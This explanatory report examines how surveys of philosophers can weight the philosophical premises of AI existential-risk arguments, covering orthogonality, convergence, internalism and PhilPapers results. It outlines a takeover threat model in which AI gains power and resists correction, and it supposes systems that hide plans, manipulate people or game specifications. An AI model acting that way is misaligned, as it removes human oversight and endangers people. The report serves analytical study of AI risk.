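# Using surveys of philosophers to weigh the philosophical premises of AI risk arguments

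## Why would anyone use a survey of philosophers to judge AI risk?

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 about long-standing questions in their field, such as free will, the existence of God and the nature of the mind. Neither survey, known as the PhilPapers surveys, included a question about whether advanced AI could end in disaster. People who write about that danger cite the surveys because some arguments on both sides depend on claims that philosophers have long disputed.

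In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) cites the 2009 survey as a sign that three such claims are highly contested. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites the 2020 survey to show that the premises of one argument against AI risk are reasonably popular. These uses are compatible because a position can be both popular and contested. But neither author explains how much such results should change a reader's estimate of the risk.

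### The argument, and where philosophy enters it

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would be one, and so might a permanent loss of control to machines. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a detailed argument that AI could bring one about by 2070. Simplified, it runs like this:

1. People build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy and persuasion.
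2. These systems pursue goals. They make plans on the basis of a model of the world, and carry them out.
3. Some of the goals are bad for people.
4. The systems gain power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. People cannot correct the systems, and lose control of their future for good.

Carlsmith's own version has six premises. One is about the incentives to build such systems, and another is that losing control of them would be a catastrophe. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so he can assign each a probability and combine them into an estimate for the whole argument. His estimate was about 5% in 2021, and he raised it to above 10% in May 2022. If a premise includes a disputed philosophical claim, estimating its probability also requires a probability for that claim, even if it is left unstated.

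Some versions of the argument rely on philosophy more than others. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, which is a philosophical thesis. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) instead breaks the worry about bad goals into engineering failures such as specification gaming, in which a system learns the goal its designers wrote down rather than the one they meant. Readers need no theory of ethics to follow an example that Thorstad (2026) mentions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, in which an agent rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible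 learned to put a bucket over its head.

The first two steps still raise a philosophical question, since a sceptic can ask whether a machine could think or have goals at all. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a standard statement of the argument, tried to avoid this question. As Müller and Cannon quote him, his definition takes no stand on conscious experience, and it seems irrelevant to him whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. A reader who believes that planning requires a mind, and that a mind requires something non-physical, will still want the question answered.

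The second step also does not specify which rule a system uses to choose between plans. Häggström imagines an AI that wants only paperclips. A stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the weaker AI changes its goal. He writes that the weaker AI gives in under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently does not under a newer and more controversial one. Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for disputes between such theories.

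Step 4 relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for so many goals that most intelligent agents will pursue them. Thorstad objects that agents don't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He also points out that step 5 contains a value judgement some philosophers would reject, for example because they think that adding happy people does not make the world better. None of the four positions in this report settles either dispute, so even a perfect reading of the survey answers on them would not be enough to assess much of the argument.

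### Can a very intelligent system have bad goals?

Most of the philosophical dispute concerns step 3. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends that step with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a brilliant system could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on one island. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point's position along one doesn't limit its position along the other.

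The word "almost" covers real exceptions. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, grants that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less capable will not stay capable for long, and no agent can function if a description of its goal would take up five planets' worth of material. It matters more that the thesis is about what could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the move from the possibility of badly motivated AI to the stronger claim that hostile AI is likely. That objection is logically sound. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for feeling safe, but estimating how often bad goals would actually arise requires other evidence, such as how developers train their systems.

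The rival view is the convergence thesis, which holds that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to pursue morally good goals, whatever goals it started with. Armstrong uses "convergence" more broadly, for the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, moral or otherwise. He adds that orthogonality could fail without any convergence, if large classes of goals turned out to be unreachable. The convergence thesis is about final goals and is a reason for comfort, but it is easy to confuse with the *instrumental* convergence thesis of step 4, which is about means and is a reason for alarm.

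One reason someone might expect intelligence to make a machine good is that humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent agent couldn't do the same. Another reason comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. If there are moral truths, as moral realism holds, a superintelligence might discover them. If judging an act right always brings some motivation to do it, as motivational internalism holds, the discovery might change what the superintelligence does.

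### The four positions

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the statement that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise with the statement that Nyx is a black cat. For a realist, both statements are meant to report facts, and both are true if they get the facts right. An anti-realist may say that the statement about Nigel expresses an attitude, or that it is meant to report a fact but no such fact exists. Some philosophers don't include independence from human thought in the definition of realism, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes minimal realism from robust realism, which adds objectivity. Robust realism is the relevant kind for AI. If moral truths depended on human attitudes, a machine could learn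 them as it learns any other fact about people, but it would be less clear why they should have authority over a machine with different attitudes.

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who judges an act right necessarily has some motivation to do it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* gives the example of a person who believes she should drive a friend to the airport but lies about a prior commitment and stays home. An internalist would say she had some motivation to go, but a stronger motive outweighed it. An externalist thinks she could sincerely believe she should go and have no motivation at all. Many philosophers prefer a weaker view, conditional internalism, which applies only to agents who meet a further condition. Dung gives psychological normality and practical rationality as examples, and observes that a superintelligence might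 not meet the condition.

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or fixed by the physical. If a man has a headache, a physicalist expects an exact physical copy of him in identical surroundings to have one too, because nothing else could make a difference. Some non-physicalists think the copy could lack the pain, because they take the feeling of a headache to be something beyond the state of the brain.

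Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about choice, and a person's position on it is what they would choose. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the chooser would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. The chooser knows all this, and nothing she does now can change the contents.

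The case for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave rich. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, one-boxers receive $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000) and two-boxers receive $11,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000, plus the certain $1,000). With these amounts, one-boxers do better on average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the puzzle does not need a near-perfect predictor. The case for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so the second box adds $1,000 whether the million is there ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or not ($1,000 instead of nothing).

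A milder version of the same conflict comes up in elections. A woman knows that her vote will not decide the result, but she also thinks that if she votes, people like her are probably voting too. If she counts that connection as a reason to vote, even though her voting does not cause theirs, she is reasoning much as many one-boxers do.

### Borrowing a weight

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is just as likely as heads on a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 in rain. In this report, a weight is the credence a person gives to a philosophical premise when using it in a larger argument.

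Some invented numbers show why the weight matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the convergence thesis is false and zero if it is true. A person with a credence of 0.2 in the thesis should then put the risk at 8% (0.8 × 10%), and a person with a credence of 0.7 should put it at 3% (0.3 × 10%). Someone who moved from the first credence to the second would cut her estimate by more than half without learning anything new about the technology.

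Häggström doubts the combination of metaethical views that would make a superintelligence moral, but he thinks it prudent to give that combination a probability strictly between zero and one. Doing so lowers the estimated risk without eliminating it. He admits that it is unclear how probabilities should apply to a metaethical claim. He also does not say what the probability should be, so a reader who wants to use his argument has to find a number elsewhere.

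A reader with no view on metaethics could study it until she formed one, which might take years. She could follow Armstrong, who sets moral realism aside because nobody can currently settle it by observation, and asks directly which goals people could build into a machine. That will satisfy her only if she finds his direct arguments convincing. She could also adopt the opinion of whichever author on AI risk she read last, but those authors chose their subject, and their philosophical views may be part of why they chose it. A survey of philosophers reaches people who have studied the disputed questions, many of whom have no stake in the AI debate. Similarly, a patient who cannot evaluate the medical literature might ask how many cardiologists favor an operation. But cardiologists can check whether patients recover, whereas philosophers have disagreed for centuries without resolution, so their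 answers may be poor evidence.

Using survey results to weigh a premise in an AI risk argument can fail for two unrelated reasons: the survey question may not match the premise, or the answers may not track the truth. PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the list for 2020, covers general positions, with questions such as "Moral motivation: externalism or internalism?" and "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Nothing on the list concerns the orthogonality thesis or existential risk from AI. Even if every philosopher surveyed accepted moral realism and internalism, and all of them were right, the orthogonality thesis could still be true. Bostrom points out that there could be objective moral facts that move anyone who fully comprehends them, yet a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty such comprehension takes.

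If the PhilPapers survey had asked outright whether a superintelligence would become morally good, the question would match the premise exactly. The answers might still be little better than guesses, since no philosopher has had a chance to check a forecast of that kind. Whether a question matches the premise is separate from whether the people answering it are reliable, and a survey can fail on either count.

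## What did philosophers answer in 2009 and 2020?

Bourget and Chalmers ran the first survey online in November 2009. They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 philosophy departments, and 931 (47%) completed it. According to *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013), 89 of the departments were in English-speaking countries, granted PhDs and scored at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of graduate programs in philosophy. They added the other ten, seven of them in continental Europe, on the advice of the ranking's editor and several other philosophers. Anyone else could also take the survey, which brought the total to 3,226 people, but the published analysis concentrates on the 931.

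The second survey ran in October and November 2020. Its target population, the philosophers it set out to cover, was much larger, at 7,685. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, it covered the regular faculty of every department that grants bachelor's degrees and has at least four members. In other countries, it covered only philosophers who had published in English and whose departments had at least four such philosophers. The survey was completed by 1,785 people (23%). Bourget and Chalmers raised the number of questions from 30 to 100. They kept the original 30 with the same wording, including those on moral realism, moral motivation, Newcomb's problem and physicalism, and asked everyone these four.

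Any claim about how opinion has changed since 2009 has to use a subgroup of the philosophers invited in 2020, because comparing the full results would confuse changes of opinion with changes in who was invited. Bourget and Chalmers defined this subgroup as 2,407 philosophers at 100 departments, picked by nearly the same criteria as in 2009. Of these, 648 (27%) completed the 2020 survey.

### What counts as an answer

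Respondents saw only a topic and the names of the rival positions, with no definitions. They could "accept" a position or "lean toward" it, and the published percentages add the two together. In 2009, for example, 32.2% accepted moral realism and 24.2% leaned toward it, for a reported total of 56.4%.

Combining "accept" and "lean toward" answers hides how firmly people hold a view. In 2009, internalism about moral motivation led externalism by 34.9% to 29.8%. But only 12.9% of respondents accepted internalism outright, while 13.2% accepted externalism. Internalism led because more people leaned toward it, and only about a quarter of respondents held either view firmly.

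Philosophers who didn't want to pick a side could accept both positions, reject both, accept something in between, call the question too unclear to answer, hold that there is no fact of the matter, say they were undecided or insufficiently familiar with the issue, or skip the question. The 2009 results group all of these together as "Other". A large "Other" share can therefore mean that philosophers have thought about a question and reject its terms, or that they have never thought about it. For Newcomb's problem, the 2009 "Other" share was 47.4%, including 23.5% who said they were insufficiently familiar with the problem, 13.3% who were undecided, and only 2% who said the question was too unclear to answer.

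The 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several positions at once, so its results come in two forms. The inclusive figure for a position is the share of respondents who endorsed it, and the exclusive figure is the share who endorsed it and nothing else. The gap can be large. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, the full list for 2020, virtue ethics has 37% inclusive support and 25% exclusive support. For the four questions that matter here, the gap is always less than three points, and it is largest for moral motivation, where internalism has 41.0% inclusive support and 38.1% exclusive support.

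Many respondents complained that the labels were too short. Bourget and Chalmers, in *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, reply that any longer explanation would have been slanted in some way, and that people would have reported the results under short labels anyway. They admit that the short labels are ambiguous, and give "internalism" as an example. It could mean that moral judgments always motivate, or only that they always motivate rational agents, which is a form of conditional internalism. Both kinds of internalist could choose the same answer, so the 41% who chose internalism in 2020 include an unknown number who would not extend the view to every possible mind.

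"Moral realism" has a similar problem, because the term leaves unclear whether moral truths must be independent of human attitudes. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers also put a more detailed question to a random sixth of respondents and to anyone else who volunteered for extra questions. Of the 1,024 people who answered, about 28% chose only naturalist realism, on which moral facts are natural facts like those that science studies, and 24% chose only non-naturalism, on which moral facts exist but are not natural ones. Another 18% chose only constructivism, on which moral truths depend in some way on the attitudes or agreement of agents. The two plainly realist options total about 52%, compared with the 62% who chose realism when the only alternative was anti-realism. Some of that 62% are probably constructivists, and so not robust realists.

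### The four results

The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each position. The first two columns are inclusive counts for the whole 2020 survey, and they differ only in whether the total includes people who skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it. The last two columns are exclusive counts with everyone included in the total, and they are the right ones for judging change over time.

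| Position | 2020, those who gave an answer | 2020, all 1,785 respondents | 2009, 99 departments | 2020, comparable departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1 | 59.8 | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1 | 25.2 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Motivational internalism | 41.0 | 32.8 | 34.9 | 29.6 |
| Motivational externalism | 39.3 | 31.5 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| One box | 31.2 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 20.1 |
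| Two boxes | 39.0 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| Physicalism | 51.9 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Non-physicalism | 32.1 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

Moral realism leads by at least two to one however one counts. Physicalism also always leads, though with only a bare majority in the wider 2020 population. The choice of total hardly affects these results because few of the 1,785 respondents skipped the questions or said they were insufficiently familiar with the issue (66 for moral realism and 52 for physicalism).

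On Newcomb's problem, 714 people, or 40% of everyone who took the survey, gave no answer. The 418 who would take two boxes are 23% of all respondents, 39% of those who gave an answer, and about 56% of those who chose a side. A writer could therefore truthfully report either that most philosophers with a view would take both boxes or that fewer than a quarter of philosophers would.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. A reader who wants to know how informed opinion divides has good reason to leave out those 714 people, because someone who has never studied Newcomb's problem is no evidence for either choice. The 56% figure also leaves out the roughly 30% who answered but chose neither option, for instance because they were undecided. That is harder to justify, because many of them presumably know the arguments and find neither side convincing.

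Moral motivation is an intermediate case, with 356 people who skipped the question or were insufficiently familiar with it. Internalism's share is 41.0% if they are excluded and 32.8% if they are included, but either way it leads externalism by only 586 people to 562. According to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 11.7% of those who did answer were undecided and 6.3% thought the question too unclear. An argument that needs internalism therefore relies on a premise that about a third of all respondents endorsed and about another third rejected.

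### What changed in eleven years

In the comparable departments, externalism overtook internalism between 2009 and 2020. Internalism fell from 34.9% to 29.6%, while externalism rose from 29.8% to 33.2%. Bourget and Chalmers measure such changes by "swing", which for a two-way question is half the change in the gap between the answers. The gap changed by about 8.7 points, so the swing was about 4.4. Only two of the 30 repeated questions had a larger swing.

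The difference between the two sets of answers is real, but it involves few people. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* reports raw counts of 325 internalists and 277 externalists for 2009. The 2020 percentages work out to 192 internalists and 215 externalists among 648 respondents, so internalism would still have been ahead if twelve externalists had answered the other way. In the higher-ranked departments, most philosophers who took a side in 2020 were externalists, but internalism was ahead in the profession as a whole, as the same survey measured it.

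Answers to the other three questions changed less, with swings of 2.7 points toward moral realism, 1.1 toward physicalism, and 0.5 toward two-boxing.

PhilPapers also compares the answers of the same people in both years, using respondents from the 2009 target group who took part again in 2020. Among them, internalism and externalism were exactly tied in both years, at 34.7% each in 2009 and 32.6% each in 2020. The balance on Newcomb's problem did not change either. There was a swing of 2.2 points toward realism and 1.2 points away from physicalism. Bourget and Chalmers take the generally small swings in this group to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. The figures are slightly weaker evidence than that because they show only net changes. If ten internalists became externalists and ten externalists became internalists, the swing would be zero. But the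 figures do suggest that the shift toward externalism came mainly from people joining and leaving the departments, or from differences in who chose to respond.

There seems to be no newer survey to check these trends against. As of June 2026, the project's home page, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers), mentioned no successor. The 2020 figures are probably still a fair guide to what philosophers think about these four questions, since none of the eight positions in the table gained or lost more than about five points in the comparable departments over eleven years.

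### The philosophers who did not respond

More than three quarters of the philosophers invited in 2020 did not complete the survey. If they differ from those who did, the published percentages misrepresent the profession. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers raised this worry about the 2009 survey, suspecting that its respondents might be disproportionately young, analytic, interested in metaphysics and epistemology, or sympathetic to the editors' views.

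Bourget and Chalmers could check some of this because a database of philosophers lists most of the people who did not respond. They could estimate each person's gender from their first name and their main area of work from their publications. In 2020, specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among respondents as in the target population, while women and historians of philosophy were each about three quarters as common. The correction gives more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented groups, until the mix matches the population.

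The corrected figures are close to the uncorrected ones. Among all respondents, moral realism falls from 59.8% to 57.7%, physicalism from 50.4% to 48.5%, two-boxing from 23.4% to 21.2%, and one-boxing from 18.7% to 17.4%. Internalism rises from 32.8% to 33.8% while externalism falls from 31.5% to 29.9%, so internalism's lead grows from about one point to about four. The 2009 correction, which used gender and region, changed every main answer by less than one percentage point.

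The correction can only adjust for characteristics that the database records, such as gender and specialization. Respondents and nonrespondents may also differ in their attitudes toward surveys. After the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers received numerous emails from nonrespondents who thought the whole idea was unphilosophical or silly. If such people also tend to have unusual views about ethics or the mind, the correction won't account for that.

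Nonresponse could bias these results. In 2020, 1,067 of the 1,785 respondents favored moral realism, but 5,900 people in the target population did not complete the survey. If half of those 5,900 are moral realists, the true share is about 52%. If 40% are, it is about 45%, less than a majority. Nothing in the data suggests that nonrespondents differ this much from respondents, but the data can't rule it out.

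Both surveys' target populations were also selective, leaning heavily toward analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments and emphasizes precise argument. Of the 1,785 respondents in 2020, 1,430 described themselves as analytic and only 113 as continental, the usual name for a group of traditions that grew out of modern French and German thought. More than half worked in the United States. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge the tilt, and they had trouble finding questions from other traditions that a mostly analytic audience could answer. One suggestion they received was "Madness: historical or ahistorical". Neither survey asked any questions from non-Western traditions.

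This tilt probably raises support slightly for two of the four positions, physicalism and moral realism. In 2009, philosophers who identified with the analytic tradition were somewhat more likely to be physicalists (a correlation of 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and moral realists (0.14). The wider 2020 population was less analytic than the comparable departments, and its share of physicalists was about seven points lower. A survey that reached philosophers in every tradition might find even less support for physicalism. The pattern is less clear for moral realism, because its share was about 60% in both groups.

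### Does the order of the questions matter?

Respondents to the 2020 survey saw the questions in different orders, so Bourget and Chalmers could check whether the order affected the answers. An answer that depends on which question came before it is a less reliable record of what a philosopher thinks.

The order of the questions strongly affected answers to the trolley problem, as earlier research had suggested it would. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Among philosophers who chose a side, 89% would divert the trolley if they saw that case first, and 78% if they saw the footbridge case first. Nearly all of the difference came from people who would not push the man. Of these, 84% would divert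 the trolley if they saw that case first, and 67% if they saw the footbridge case first. Apparently some of those who had just refused to kill one person to save five felt that they should refuse again.

Bourget and Chalmers also tested nine other pairs of related questions they had chosen in advance, including the question on physicalism paired with one about consciousness. None had a significant effect once they corrected for the number of tests.

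Finally, Bourget and Chalmers tested every ordered pair of the 100 questions, a total of 9,900 comparisons. At their strict threshold, chance alone would produce about one positive result, and they found two. One was the trolley effect. The other concerned cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs that can be true or false. About 80% of respondents endorsed it when they saw the question before one on whether concepts are innate or learned, but only 61% did when they saw it after. The two topics have no obvious connection. The result remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but they leave open whether it is a real effect or a fluke.

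If an unrelated question really can move answers on cognitivism by 19 points, it might move answers on moral realism too, because most realists are cognitivists and answers to the two questions are closely correlated (0.6 in 2020). The search found no effect that strong on realism or on any of the other three questions, although it could have missed weaker effects.

### How well do philosophers know each other's views?

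In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers also tested whether philosophers know their colleagues' views without a survey. They used a second questionnaire, the metasurvey, which asked people to predict the results of the first. They wanted to correct false beliefs about the profession, and they do not claim that a popular view is more likely to be true.

The participants were 216 philosophers from the 99 departments. They greatly underestimated how many people would give "Other" answers, so Bourget and Chalmers removed those answers and rescaled the rest to total 100%. The percentages below are therefore shares of the philosophers who chose a side, and are higher than the 2009 figures in the earlier table.

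| Position | Average guess (%) | Actual result (%) | Average size of an individual's error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 52.9 | 67.0 | 17.4 |
| Motivational internalism | 54.0 | 54.0 | 12.1 |
| Two boxes | 60.0 | 59.6 | 15.7 |
| Physicalism | 72.4 | 67.6 | 11.7 |

Across all 30 questions, individual guesses were off by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers point out that on a two-way question, an error of this size is like mistaking a 35 to 65 split for an even one, or the reverse. The worst collective mistake was about aesthetics. Philosophers expected 68% of their colleagues to think aesthetic value is subjective, but 46% did.

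Philosophers' guesses about how the profession divides on moral motivation and Newcomb's problem were very accurate on average, but only because individual errors canceled out. A typical guess about Newcomb's problem was off by about 16 points. Averaging a couple of hundred guesses would have matched the survey's result on that question almost perfectly, but asking one philosopher would have been a poor substitute for the survey.

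Averaging people's estimates did not help with moral realism, because too many people were wrong in the same direction. They expected a nearly even split, but realists outnumbered anti-realists by two to one. Bourget and Chalmers found that people slightly underestimated the popularity of their own views across the whole metasurvey, which suggests that they were not projecting their opinions onto their colleagues. Anyone who had weighed the premises of an AI risk argument by what philosophers thought their colleagues believed would have given moral realism 14 points less support than it had.

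## Would moral realism and motivational internalism make a superintelligent AI good?

Dung examines an argument for the convergence thesis that he credits to Häggström. It combines moral realism with motivational internalism, but written out in full it needs five premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would come to know them.
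3. Judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it.
4. This holds for every possible agent, not only for humans.
5. The motivation outweighs the agent's other goals.

Together these premises rule out the standard example in this debate, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the planet and everyone on it to make more. Such a system would discover that killing everyone for raw material is wrong, and so would not do it.

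Moral realism (there are moral truths) and motivational internalism (moral judgment motivates) are only two of the argument's five premises. A philosopher could accept both and still think that a machine might never learn the moral truths, that the link to motivation exists only in creatures like us, or that the motivation is usually weak. If any premise fails, the argument gives no assurance that a superintelligence would be good, though that doesn't show that it would be bad.

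Even if the argument succeeds, a morally good superintelligence might not be safe for people. Dung mentions the possibility that human extinction is morally good, in which case a moral superintelligence might bring it about. He adds that people probably ought not to resist if so. Few readers will think this likely, but the convergence thesis implies only that a superintelligence would act morally, which protects humanity only if morality requires protecting it.

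### Would it know the moral truths?

A superintelligence is by definition better than people at almost every kind of thinking, and moral reasoning is a kind of thinking. A realist can also argue that a system would have to master truths about numbers to take over the world, and nobody can see or touch numbers, so it would be strange if the system could not learn moral truths too.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who adopts a false claim will often run into a contradiction eventually, but a false moral view may never produce one. Someone can consistently believe, for example, that only his compatriots' suffering matters. If reasoning mainly removes inconsistencies, systems that start from different moral assumptions could reason flawlessly and still reach different moral views, and nothing in their reasoning would show which is true.

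In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss another doubt, which is whether human values track moral truth. They imagine a person who learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might be true by luck, but she no longer has good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped human values by favoring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, which need not have included knowledge of moral truths. An AI that learned its ethics from human writing would learn from people whose values came about this way.

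These debunking arguments are extremely controversial, as Dale and Saad acknowledge, partly because they might undermine many other beliefs. But an AI could change its values in response to such an argument whether or not it is sound. A system that started with decent values might abandon them after reflection, so reflection does not necessarily improve an AI's values.

These points do not make the premise about knowledge the weakest of the five. If realism is true, people presumably know some moral truths already, such as that it is wrong to torture children for fun. A superintelligence that knew only as much about morality as an ordinary person would know that it is wrong to kill everyone to make paperclips.

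### How much motivation does internalism promise?

Most forms of internalism imply only that a moral judgment comes with some motivation, not that this is the person's strongest motivation (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues 2014, *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*). They are therefore consistent with someone judging that she ought to drive her friend to the airport but staying home, as long as she has some motivation to go.

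Whether moral motivation would make an AI safe depends on how strong it is, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose a system scores each plan by a weighted average of paperclips and moral goodness, each measured from 0 to 1. One plan kills everyone and makes as many paperclips as possible, scoring 1 for paperclips and 0 for morality. A harmless plan scores 0.6 for paperclips and 1 for morality. If the weight on morality is *w*, the system prefers the harmless plan only if 0.6(1 − *w*) + *w* is greater than 1 − *w*, which requires *w* to be above about 0.29. A system with a weight of 0.1 would therefore kill everyone, even though it would have some motivation to spare humanity, as internalism requires.

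The threshold is lower if the AI gives up little by treating people decently. If leaving people alone would mean making only 1% fewer paperclips, a weight of 0.01 would be enough. So a weak moral motive might save lives if a superintelligence has resources to spare. But internalism implies only that the weight is above zero, not how large it is.

Conditional internalism gives the argument even less support. If the condition is being psychologically normal by human standards, an AI could easily fail to meet it. The philosopher Michael Smith instead requires practical rationality. If that is only skill at choosing means to ends, a superintelligence would have it, but it is hard to see why such skill should turn a moral judgment into a motive. If it includes being moved by moral reasons, a paperclip maximizer isn't practically rational. The argument would then have to show that nobody could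 build a superintelligence that isn't moved by moral reasons, which is what the convergence thesis was supposed to establish.

Realism and internalism are also in tension. Realists usually take moral judgments to be beliefs about facts that hold regardless of what people care about. Björnsson and colleagues observe that this leaves it unclear how moral judgments would motivate anyone. If beliefs alone can't motivate, as David Hume thought, and moral judgments necessarily do, then moral judgments are not ordinary beliefs, and many philosophers conclude that they are more like desires. Anyone who accepts both realism and internalism therefore has to explain how a belief about an independent fact can motivate someone by itself. Dung thinks being a realist clearly makes a philosopher more likely to be an externalist.

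### Talking about right and wrong without caring

Dung grants a strong internalism that applies to every agent, to give the convergence argument its best chance. He still thinks the argument fails, because it depends on reading internalism as a prediction about what moral judgments cause, when it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment.

His case rests on amoralists, people who understand morality very well and don't care about it. An amoralist might teach moral philosophy, give excellent ethical advice, and feel no pull to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that they sincerely judge that they ought to do anything. Some say an amoralist uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong, while others say she doesn't fully grasp the word.

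A superintelligence might likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this, because it restricts only what counts as a genuine moral judgment. It implies that the AI's statement didn't express one, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

A defender of the argument could answer that an AI without genuine moral judgments would lack some knowledge, and so would not be a superintelligence. But the AI would not need those judgments for most purposes, which weakens the reply. To persuade people, bargain with them or hide its plans, it needs to predict what they will judge to be wrong and how they will react. A caterer who isn't Jewish can learn every rule of kosher cooking, and answer questions about it better than most of his clients, without feeling any obligation to keep kosher. An AI could know human morality in the same way without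 making any moral judgments.

*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* offers a way to describe what such a system would have. It distinguishes thin belief, which is only storing a claim as true, from thick belief, which adds something like emotion, endorsement or a readiness to act. It describes an earlier experiment about a student whose parents taught her that the Earth is the center of the universe. She gives the correct answer in a physics exam but still sides with her parents. Nearly half of the participants said that she knew the Earth goes round the Sun but did not believe it. When asked whether she "thinks" so "at least on some level", many more said yes.

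The paper then applies the distinction to morality in four experiments about characters who have lost all motivation to do what they say they ought to do. Participants' judgments depended on whether they were asked about thick or thin belief. The paper concludes that internalism is true of thick moral belief, externalism is true of thin moral belief, and the long dispute between the two is merely verbal. If so, the convergence argument requires a superintelligence to have thick moral beliefs, but its superior intelligence gives reason to expect only thin ones.

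Other experiments suggest that ordinary opinion is less settled. In a study by Shaun Nichols, 85% of 26 students said that John, a psychopath who kills people for money and doesn't care that it is wrong, really understands that hurting others is wrong. When Björnsson and colleagues repeated the study with the same wording on 93 people, only 48% agreed. After further studies with more detailed stories, they concluded that most people use some internalist notion of moral belief. This gives some support to internalism as an account of what people mean. But John is just as dangerous whether or not people call his state a moral belief, and the same is true of an AI.

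### Can reason change a goal?

Hume held that beliefs motivate action only with the help of a desire, which fits the orthogonality thesis. A driver who learns that the bridge ahead has collapsed will turn around only if she wants to live. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that learned every moral truth would have no reason to stop unless it already wanted to be moral. Kant held instead that reason itself requires some aims, and that a fully rational agent would be moral. If he was right, and if rationality grows with intelligence, a superintelligence should be more moral than people are.

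Bostrom resists the second of those conditions. His claim is about intelligence, not rationality, which many philosophers take to include more than skill at planning. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, unless it will happen on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he knows how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be brilliant at prediction and planning, and that these abilities are what matter for forecasting what a powerful system will do.

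The orthogonality thesis also does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate without desires. Bostrom allows that some beliefs might motivate on their own and describes three ways the thesis could still hold, all of which a defender of convergence has to rule out. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or its makers might build it so unlike a human that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers the world toward some goal.

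Some realists think the Tuesday case helps them. They argue that it would be odd for a mind that reasoned far better than any human about physics, economics and psychology to be blind only to what is worth doing. Some clever people deny evolution, but nobody expects a superintelligence to. One moral realist who argues this way has a credence of about 85% in realism and near 50% in the orthogonality thesis, and still puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%.

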